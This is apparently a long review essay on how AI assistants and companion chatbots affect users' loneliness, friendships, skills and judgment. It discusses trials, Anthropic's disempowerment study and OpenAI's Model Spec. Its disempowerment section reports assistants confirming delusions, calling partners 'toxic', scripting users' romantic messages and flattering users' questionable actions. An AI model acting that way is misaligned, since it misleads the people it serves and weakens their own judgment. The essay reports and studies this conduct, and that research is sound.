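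The order of events is some evidence that chatbots contribute to loneliness, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. A man whose marriage is breaking up may start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier in June, and he might have been even lonelier without it.

In *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots for conversation and role play, and collected 413,509 messages. Users who chatted more often, shared more personal information or had fewer human relationships rated their own wellbeing lower. Here too, unhappiness could be the reason for the chatting, since companion users are often lonely to begin with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which 90% of student users of a companion chatbot were lonely, against 53% of comparable students.

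### Warmer and colder versions of the same model

Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the paper on socioaffective alignment, has since tested how people respond to a model that seeks a relationship with them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,026 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. To do so, they found a direction v in the model's internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking answers, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state h:

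h′ = h + λv, with λ between −1 (coldest) and +1 (warmest).

At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaves as if λ were 0.27, which makes it mildly warm.

After one conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially if they had a warm version. They also became more interested in AI companionship in the future. People liked moderately warm models most and were most attached to them.

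Of the participants, 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which can be an early sign of dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 20 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. A month with a warm model had no detectable effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection (estimated difference 0.05 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.13).

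This doesn't show that AI has no effect on people's friendships, because the main comparison was between people who all had an AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a trial with the same limitation. The trial assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

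Voice chatbots at first seemed to protect people from loneliness better than text chatbots did, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and spent less time with other people. But people chose how much to use it, so we can't tell whether heavy use caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

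### Studies that found relief or no harm

Some experiments have found that AI relieves loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of companion chatbots. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot made people feel significantly less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a small effect, and a useless one had none, so the relief came from more than passing the time. People who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely.

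In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people worked through questions designed to make strangers feel close. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner, but only if they thought the AI was human. Users of AI assistants know they are talking to an AI, so this result is weak evidence about them. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. People who rarely see anyone have little human contact for a chatbot to displace.

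These findings are compatible with the French ones. A man could feel less lonely after each of 28 conversations and still be lonelier at the end of the month, if the conversations made him a little less likely to ring anyone. De Freitas and colleagues measured relief over minutes and days. That relief is worth having, but their results don't show whether people saw less of their friends.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no overall effect on friendships. The researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

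Unlike the French control group, the word-game players had a daily task, which makes the comparison fairer. But only 155 people finished, far too few to detect effects as small as those Zhao and colleagues found. The trial is therefore good evidence against large harm over three weeks but provides little evidence about small or slow harm.

In this trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but their scores on an 18-item questionnaire about their social lives showed no such link. Either the questionnaire missed a real benefit or these users were wrong to think there was one, which matters for anyone who wants to rely on users' own judgment.

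Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, also report a result that favours companions. They surveyed 467 American and British adults who use AI socially, and sorted them into five groups by how close they felt to it and how useful they found it. Average loneliness on a seven-point scale was 2.6 in the closest group and 4.1 in the most detached. People who felt closer to the AI also tended to find it more useful, so their companion was often also a tool. Three quarters of respondents had chosen a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion.

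The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show that closeness to an AI reduces loneliness. The closest group was also small, at about 30 people (6.5% of the sample). Group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, but 34% of the variation in how cared for and connected people said the AI made them feel. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet an immediate need for connection without necessarily resolving people's isolation from each other.

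There is moderately good evidence that everyday use of assistants displaces some human contact, and the average effect over a few weeks appears to be small. It is less clear whether companions displace friends when people choose to use them, because the French participants were told to use them and the surveys can't separate cause from effect. Nobody has yet run a trial lasting a year, so we don't know whether small effects build up or fade as people adjust.

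### What each conception registers

The conceptions lead to the same judgment about much of the French result. Few people want to be lonely or depressed, so on a choice-centered conception the month went badly for those who became so, even though they enjoyed the conversations. A hedonist would agree, and this judgment doesn't depend on friendship being good in itself.

The two conceptions disagree about someone who sees less of her friends but feels fine. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study that found both effects. Suppose a woman's anxiety eases after she starts talking to a companion every evening, and she drifts away from her choir. On the endorsement version of the choice-centered conception, the change is good for her if she understands and accepts the trade. On a relational conception, losing the choir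 is a loss whether or not she accepts it, though perhaps one worth bearing. On the capability approach, it matters whether the choir would let her return.

Designers with different conceptions of wellbeing would also judge Zhao and colleagues' result differently. Giving up AI left people's mood and general wellbeing about the same but brought them into contact with more people. A relational designer would count that contact as a clear gain. A hedonist would count only the slight drop in loneliness, which she would have to weigh against the lost help. A choice-centered designer would want to know what the participants thought of the change. Two weeks after the trial, those who had given up AI for longer reported a greater sense of autonomy and less AI use than the others. They may have found they preferred living that way, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups'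 use didn't differ significantly.

A designer who takes a relational view of wellbeing can also miss a loss of friendship by choosing the wrong measure. Sahandi and Banks's measure of relatedness covers how interacting with the AI affects a person's feelings of closeness and care. A company could raise that score by making its assistant warmer, and then report better relationships even among users who spend no time with other people. A measure is evidence about a relational target only if it includes questions about other people, as the French survey did with its questions about dinners.

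### Judging a message and judging a year

It is tempting to conclude that choice-centered designers look at single answers while relational designers look at whole lives. But which good one measures and how long one measures it for are separate decisions. Each conception can be applied at either scale:

| | After one answer | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice-centered** | Did you get what you asked for? | Knowing what changed, would you choose this year again? |
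| **Capability** | Could you have asked a person instead? | Whom could you call if you fell ill? |
| **Relational** | Did this answer lead you towards anyone, or save you from having to ask? | Whom do you see, and who turns to you? |

If one in seventy of the newcomer's 3,650 questions that year would otherwise have led to an evening with somebody, she lost about 52 evenings. She couldn't have known which questions those were, so she could reasonably be glad of each answer and still regret losing so many evenings.

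Kirk and colleagues show that the time scale matters even if we measure only what people like. A company that tested its models with single conversations would have seen an 11-point advantage for warmth, nearly three times the advantage a month later. They point out that developers usually train models on such short-term preferences.

Relational designers can be just as short-sighted. An assistant rewarded each time it suggested calling a friend would score well on each answer, but by the end of the year its user might be ignoring the suggestions, or her friends might no longer be answering her calls.

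Asking about the whole year also has drawbacks, because people forget how things were and the answer comes too late to prevent the loss. These are further reasons to ask at the start and again during the year.

### Ten friends who stop asking for favours

A person can also lose contact because other people use assistants, as Amal did when her colleagues dropped a weekly dinner. Suppose that in a group of ten friends, everyone asks each of the others for one small favour a month, such as looking over a letter or explaining a tax form. Ana, one of the ten, has 18 of these conversations a month, nine that she starts and nine that her friends start.

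Then they all get assistants that can do the favours equally well. Each time Ana asks her assistant instead of a friend, she saves effort and embarrassment worth 3 points. She also loses a conversation worth 2 points, so she comes out 1 point ahead. But the friend she didn't ask also loses a conversation worth 2 points.

| Who has stopped asking | Ana's conversations a month | Ana's gain or loss |
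|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 0 |
| Only Ana | 9 | +9 |
| Only her nine friends | 9 | −18 |
| All ten | 0 | −9 |

Ana is 9 points better off if she stops asking, whatever her friends do. The same is true of each friend, so they all stop. Ana gains 9 points from her own choice but loses 18 from her friends' choices, so she ends up 9 points worse off than before, as does each of them.

The result depends on the numbers. Let s be the effort saved by not asking, a the value of the conversation to the person who asks, and b its value to the friend. People stop asking if s is greater than a. When all n friends stop, each person's total changes by

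(n − 1)(s − a − b),

which is negative if s is less than a + b. The friends therefore make themselves worse off whenever s lies between a and a + b. If being asked is a nuisance, so that b is zero or less, they are all better off with the assistants. Many people would be glad never to see another friend's tax form.

The example also assumes that the friends don't replace the lost conversations. They might use the time they save to have dinner together, in which case the assistants would have helped them. But Zhao and colleagues' participants apparently hadn't done this, since they saw more people once they gave up AI, without working less. Favours also give people a reason to get in touch, and someone who would happily ring a friend about a form may feel awkward ringing for no reason.

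### Could anyone's endorsement reveal the loss?

Suppose a researcher explains all this to the ten friends and asks each one, "Do you approve of using your assistant instead of asking your friends?" Each can truthfully say yes. They have the facts, nobody has manipulated them, and each would lose 9 points by being the only one to go back to asking friends. All ten therefore pass the tests of endorsement and history, even though they are all worse off than before.

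If the researcher instead asked, "Would you prefer it if all ten of you still asked each other?", each would again say yes. Informed endorsement can therefore reveal the loss if people are asked about what the group does, but not if they are asked only about their own use, however well informed they are and however long a period the question covers.

Ana might not know enough to answer the better question. Each friend asks her for only one favour a month, so one friend's silence wouldn't stand out. If all of them go quiet over a year, she may think they are busy or have lost interest in her. Her assistant's maker can't tell her otherwise, because her account contains no record of the calls she didn't get. A relational designer who counted Ana's conversations would notice the drop but not know its cause. The count also wouldn't show whether her friends had enjoyed being asked, so someone would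 have to ask them.

The same problem affects experiments. Suppose researchers took away Ana's assistant after all ten friends had stopped asking. She would start asking again and have nine conversations a month, half as many as she used to have. She would be 9 points worse off than with the assistant, so the researchers would conclude that the assistant was good for her. If they took away all ten assistants, everyone would gain 9 points. In France and the United States, researchers assigned people individually, and presumably most of the participants' friends went on using AI as before. To measure what happens when everyone uses an assistant, researchers would have to assign whole groups of friends or colleagues.

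Economists have described social media as a collective trap, in which people use a product although they would prefer that nobody did. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, think that romantic chatbots are the opposite case. After correcting for people suppressing their demand, they estimate that a free romantic companion benefits consumers overall. That may be right about the users, but consumer surplus measures what a product is worth to the person who uses it, so it leaves out the loss to a friend who no longer hears from that person.

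Ana can't recover her old social life by changing her own habits, because half of it depended on other people asking her. She could propose that the ten of them have dinner on the first Friday of every month. This would take one evening a month from each of them, and they could see each other without needing a practical reason, such as a tax form.

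## Lost skills and surrendered judgment

The newcomer lost half her evenings with friends, and she also lost the ability to find and fix bugs without help. Her work doesn't show the lost skill because the assistant still fixes the bugs. To measure the loss, someone would have to test her without the assistant and compare her ability with what it was a year ago, or with what it would be now if she had never used the assistant.

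These comparisons can give different results. If she could repair three faults a day unaided in January but only two in December, she has lost part of her skill. If she can still repair three, she has lost nothing she had, but junior programmers usually improve, and with a year's practice she might have reached six. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) report a recent name for this missed improvement, "never-skilling". *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that losing a skill is fairly easy to notice, because people start failing tests they used to pass. Someone who never acquired the skill has no better past results to compare with.

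### Endoscopists before and after AI

Endoscopists pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some now use an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors do worse without AI after getting used to it. Budzyń and colleagues published that study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

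A study in Poland covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for some other patients, they found one in 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study didn't randomize doctors or patients, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

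*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
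| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but three who found few polyps did few colonoscopies in the last phase. After adjusting for who did the examinations, the group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly either, though a fall to about 23% is within the uncertainty.

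Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. They tested doctors after taking the AI away, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it on other patients. The Polish doctors may therefore have got used to looking less carefully, a habit that could disappear once the AI is gone. An earlier finding that endoscopists move their eyes less when the AI is on gives this some support. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill. Its experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it, and its beginners were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden any decline.

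### Practising with an assistant

Evidence that people fail to acquire skills is stronger, because researchers can assign learners at random. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, pupils practised with books and notes alone, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor version that had the solutions and gave hints instead of answers. All pupils then took an exam without help. The scores below, out of 100, add the estimated effect of each version to the control group's average.

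| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores. Both tools would have looked successful from practice scores alone, and many pupils thought they were. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated their exam performance.

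Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the problem was pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Bad answers may also have contributed, since the chatbot got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces the risk of learning a wrong method but makes copying more tempting.

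Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect within minutes. In their largest experiment, American adults worked through 11 fraction problems, one group with GPT-5 and a control group without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The GPT-5 group solved 71% of these, against 77% for the control group. An earlier experiment had produced a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its exclusion rules had removed more of the weaker participants from the control group than from the group with the assistant.

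Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, but the assistant's users had missed some practice and may also have lost patience. In the earlier experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. However, there was no penalty for skipping, and the difference was smaller and no longer significant in the larger experiment. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task.

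Some learners do better with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without an AI assistant. Those with an assistant scored higher on a test they took without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

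These results may differ because the assistant took over different work in each study. The Turkish pupils were supposed to learn to solve problems, and the chatbot solved the problems for them. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, and their students spent less time writing and more time reading about it. The result might have been different if they had tested essay writing.

### Programmers learning a new library

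*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the newcomer's case. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Then everyone took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group with the assistant and 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

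People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work out what was wrong, which is probably why they got better at it. In the first pilot study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without an assistant used one anyway.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assistant's users into six groups.

| What they did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
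| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The newcomer, who asks why a test keeps failing, would probably belong in the last row, the group that was slowest and scored lowest on the quiz. But that group had only four people, and they may have needed more help with errors because they were already weaker programmers.

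None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the experiment measured only a failure to acquire a skill. It also lasted about an hour, and a programmer who uses a library every day may learn it eventually, with or without an assistant.

### Skills at work

In a trial with 487 management consultants, those given ChatGPT and some training did better than a control group at data science tasks outside their expertise. When the researchers tested them without ChatGPT, they found no sign that the consultants had learned to do the work themselves. Neely (2026), in *The skill was in the tool, not the person*, warns managers against mistaking such results for professional growth. But the consultants hadn't become worse at anything, and ChatGPT had helped them do useful work that they couldn't do alone before or afterward.

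Riva and colleagues describe a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the lawyers who had used it did better, mostly because of the seniors. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than juniors who had worked without it. An expert may learn from a good draft because she can see why it is good. In another study, customer-support workers kept part of their productivity gains when their AI system went down.

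*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that AI was replacing practice were correlated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI. The correlation doesn't show that AI caused the slower improvement. A shorter experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

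There is good evidence that people learn less when an assistant does the part of the work they were meant to practise. It is much less certain that experienced people lose skills they already have, or that any of these effects last. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) gives the same warning about the trials with pupils and programmers, and cites another experiment that found no loss of skill after assistance. No trial has followed anyone through a year like the newcomer's.

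Even a small loss of skill can matter if people need that skill to check the assistant's work, as the surgeon does. Similarly, someone who always asks an assistant whether her friends are treating her well may become less able to tell when its answer is bad.

### A definition of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this kind of surrender in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

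1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or
3. her actions, or those that others take on her behalf, don't fit her values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that jobs matter more than trees. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't match what she thinks. They define values as lasting principles that guide a person in many situations, so wanting a biscuit doesn't count.

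The definition is choice-centered. It is closest to the endorsement and history versions, because it depends on whether a person's judgments are really her own. But it also requires accurate beliefs, which someone can lack even when she sincerely approves of everything she does.

A conversation rarely reveals a person's values or what she does afterwards. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale from none to severe.

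| Potential for | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant doesn't correct a mistaken statistic | It confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Borrowed value judgments | The user occasionally asks what it thinks is right | She hands her moral judgments over to it systematically |
| Actions that aren't her own | She asks whether to send a message now | She leaves many decisions to it, in many parts of her life |

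They also recorded four "amplifying factors", which they thought might make disempowerment more likely but did not count as disempowerment. These were treating the assistant as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, for example after a bereavement. Each was associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

The sample covered one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a fairly lenient test, since it counts as agreement when one rater chooses "mild" and the other "moderate".

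Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe type, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for borrowed judgments and for actions that weren't the user's own was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

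In the worst cases, the assistant told people that they were prophets or that strangers were stalking them. It called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users when to leave them. It wrote romantic messages word for word, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them, and users came back after each reply to ask for the next message.

A smaller number of conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users had adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases. The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always come back to say so,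 but with events this rare, even occasional mistakes by the rating model could inflate the count.

Most users with false beliefs had no regrets and thanked the assistant for helping them see the truth. Asking whether they endorsed its help would have missed the harm, unless someone had first convinced them that their beliefs were false.

### Approval of answers that weaken judgment

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but far below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. The low approval makes sense because the researchers often recognized these cases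 by the users' regret.

So people withdraw their approval once they notice the harm, but they often don't notice it. They may have liked the assistant's warmth or confidence, and nobody offered them a better answer to compare, so their approval doesn't show that they want an assistant to weaken their judgment. Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations during the year, but the people giving ratings may have changed, and Sharma and colleagues can't say what caused the rise.

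In research that Riva and colleagues summarize, language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the actions were questionable. Participants preferred the more flattering models and trusted them more. In a separate experiment, people relied less on bad AI advice when the program made them stop and think, but they liked that program less.

People don't always prefer a more flattering model. In a study of 1,500 people making economic decisions, a somewhat sycophantic model still made their choices more accurate where there was a right answer. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, people found it less useful. Perhaps they could see its faults more easily in questions about money than in relationship quarrels.

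### Would a reward model discourage it?

Since developers train assistants partly on people's preferences, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit such answers, for example by asking the assistant what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A language model marked which answers were disempowering. The researchers then used the reward model to select the best of N answers and checked how often the selected answer was disempowering as N grew.

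An invented example shows what to look for. Suppose a share p of the answers is disempowering. A reward model that always avoided them would choose one only if all N were disempowering, which has probability

pᴺ.

One that always sought them out would find one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is 0.5 and N is 4, these come to about 6% and 94%. With a reward model that had no bias either way, the figure would stay at 50% however many answers it chose from.

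The reward model they tested, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, behaved much like the indifferent one and didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The thumbs-up ratings gave reason to fear a worse result, but training with this reward model would still do little to correct an assistant that already gave such answers. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so we can't infer from them how often the problem comes up in ordinary use.

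It is also debatable which responses the grader should have marked. When a user leaves a moral question to the assistant, the grader marks a direct answer as disempowering, but not a question about her own values. Yet if the newcomer wants to know whether she was unfair to her brother, an honest "yes, a little" may help her more than another question. Sharma and colleagues found that the grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training an assistant against this grader might therefore teach it to give the same verdicts with polite disclaimers added.

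### When a lost skill counts

On this definition, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who gets satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars, but still knows where she is and can go where she wants.

This exclusion is sensible because otherwise nearly every useful tool would count as disempowering. Neely notes that calculators didn't destroy numeracy, though he thinks generative AI is different because it does things people haven't yet learned to do themselves. The navigator's loss is also small on the capability approach, like that of the driver who relies on satellite navigation.

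But many working skills are abilities to notice or recognize things. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma has a false belief about his patient. The newcomer can't reliably recognize a bad repair, so she may believe that a program works when it doesn't. Even the Turkish pupils were wrong about how much they had learned. All of them could count as disempowered under the definition, so it excludes less than the example of the stars suggests.

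Losing a skill can also matter because the person cares about it. In a survey of American health workers mentioned in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 77% of physicians said they worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI. A translator who has always wanted to master Portuguese may be acting against her own values if she passes every page to an assistant, whereas a colleague who does the same but only wants to pay the rent is not.

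The definition still differs from the capability approach because, as Sharma and colleagues say, it concerns what happens to a person and not what she is capable of. Under the definition, nothing has gone wrong as long as the assistant makes good repairs, because the newcomer's beliefs about her programs are true. On the capability approach, her ability is already less secure, even if the service never fails.

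The study would miss most lost skills of either kind. Its first step removed purely technical conversations, and it counted being unable to function without AI only as an amplifying factor. To protect privacy, the researchers also looked at each conversation separately. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that more records of this kind wouldn't be enough, because they show people using the skills they have but give little sign of whether anyone is forming new ones. A pupil who asks for an answer because he is stuck looks much like one who is checking his own answer.

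### When missing friends counts

The other excluded case is someone who values deep, lasting friendships but doesn't have them. She understands the people around her and keeps making an effort, but they live too far away or have other priorities. Sharma and colleagues say she isn't situationally disempowered, because she sees, judges and acts well even though her circumstances keep her from having what she values.

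They give several reasons for defining it this way. People's circumstances vary widely, and they think a prisoner and a millionaire can each understand their situation and act on their values within it. They also believe people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that replaced the user's idea of a good life with its own would itself disempower her. And a single conversation contains little information about the rest of someone's life.

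The argument about discovering one's own values doesn't support this exclusion. The woman in the example already values friendship, so counting its absence as a loss wouldn't impose anything on her. That argument would apply to the retired sailor, who doesn't want company.

The argument about circumstances is better. If Ana's friends had moved away, it would be unfair to blame her assistant, and a measure that separates bad luck from bad judgment is useful. But assistants can change people's circumstances as well as their minds. Ana's nine friends stopped asking her for favours when they got assistants. She might understand what had happened, care about it, and invite them all to dinner. She would then be fully empowered on this definition but still have fewer conversations than before. Sharma and colleagues accept that their framework leaves such cases out, and call for work on how AI might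 narrow the actions open to people.

The third part of the definition can also cover a lack of friendship. It applies if a man values his friends but spends every evening with a chatbot, because his actions don't fit his values. To recognize this, a researcher would have to know what the man values and how he spends his evenings, but he might mention neither to the chatbot. He might also have come to value friendship less because he has so little of it.

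The invented cases below show how the definition compares with the other ways of judging an assistant.

| Case | Situational disempowerment | Capability approach | Relational conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant persuades a man that his colleagues are plotting against him | Yes | Yes, if he can no longer work with them | Yes, if he avoids them |
| A woman sends her sister an apology that the assistant wrote, and later feels it was false | Yes | Probably not | Yes, and for her sister too |
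| A programmer can repair faults only with an assistant | Only when she trusts a bad repair, or if she wanted to learn | Yes, because her ability is insecure | Not directly |
| A man's friends stop ringing because they ask their assistants instead | No | Yes, if he can't easily see them another way | Yes |

The sister in the second case also has a false belief, that she received a sincere apology. The study wouldn't have recorded it, because it covered only the people talking to Claude.

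In the newcomer's case, the screening model would have filtered out most of her questions about failing tests. It might have rated the one about her brother as mild, since she asked for an opinion and could still disagree with it. Quite possibly none of her 3,650 requests would have looked worrying. But if she had said in January that she wanted to become a good programmer and keep her old friend, a researcher who knew how she had spent the year could say that many of her actions didn't fit her values, even though each conversation was harmless when read alone.

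## Writing either target into a specification

To prevent the newcomer's losses, a company would have to tell its assistant what to do differently, even though each of her 3,650 requests seemed to need only a good answer. OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 both include guidance meant to protect people's choices and their ties to others. Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for companion chatbots.

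### OpenAI's rule on real-world ties

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) calls the assistant a tool for empowering users and developers, and aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. The sentence stating that aim also mentions people's ability to use and customize the tool, so autonomy here seems to mean mostly control over the product, which is less than Frankfurt or Christman meant by it.

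That version also introduced a section called "Respect real-world ties". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that it discourages language or behavior that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. The section gives the assistant four main instructions:

1. Support the user's connection to the wider world, even if she sees the assistant as a kind of companion.
2. Don't engage her in a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions".
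3. Help her find her own way in the world instead of making decisions for her.
4. Don't escalate emotional closeness unprompted, for example by flirting.

If a companion left the widower in the remote village perfectly content and no longer interested in visitors, it would fail the second instruction because of the word "desire", but it would succeed under the preference version of the choice-centered conception. The third instruction is choice-centered, so the section mixes the two conceptions.

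How much an instruction matters depends on who can switch it off. OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Respecting real-world ties |
| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model | How a shop's assistant handles refunds |
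| User | Users or developers, if they say so explicitly | Not misleading other people |
| Guideline | Users or developers, even by implication | Not swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |

OpenAI's specification puts the rule on real-world ties at its top level, among rules meant mostly to prevent catastrophes, physical harm and lawbreaking, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models can't remove it. The aim of maximizing autonomy appears only in the overview, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, although OpenAI separately commits not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy.

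OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, where users can override them most easily, and gives avoiding paternalism as a reason. Its rule on social ties mainly limits what the assistant does and leaves users free to see nobody, so it would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI ranks friendship above choice.

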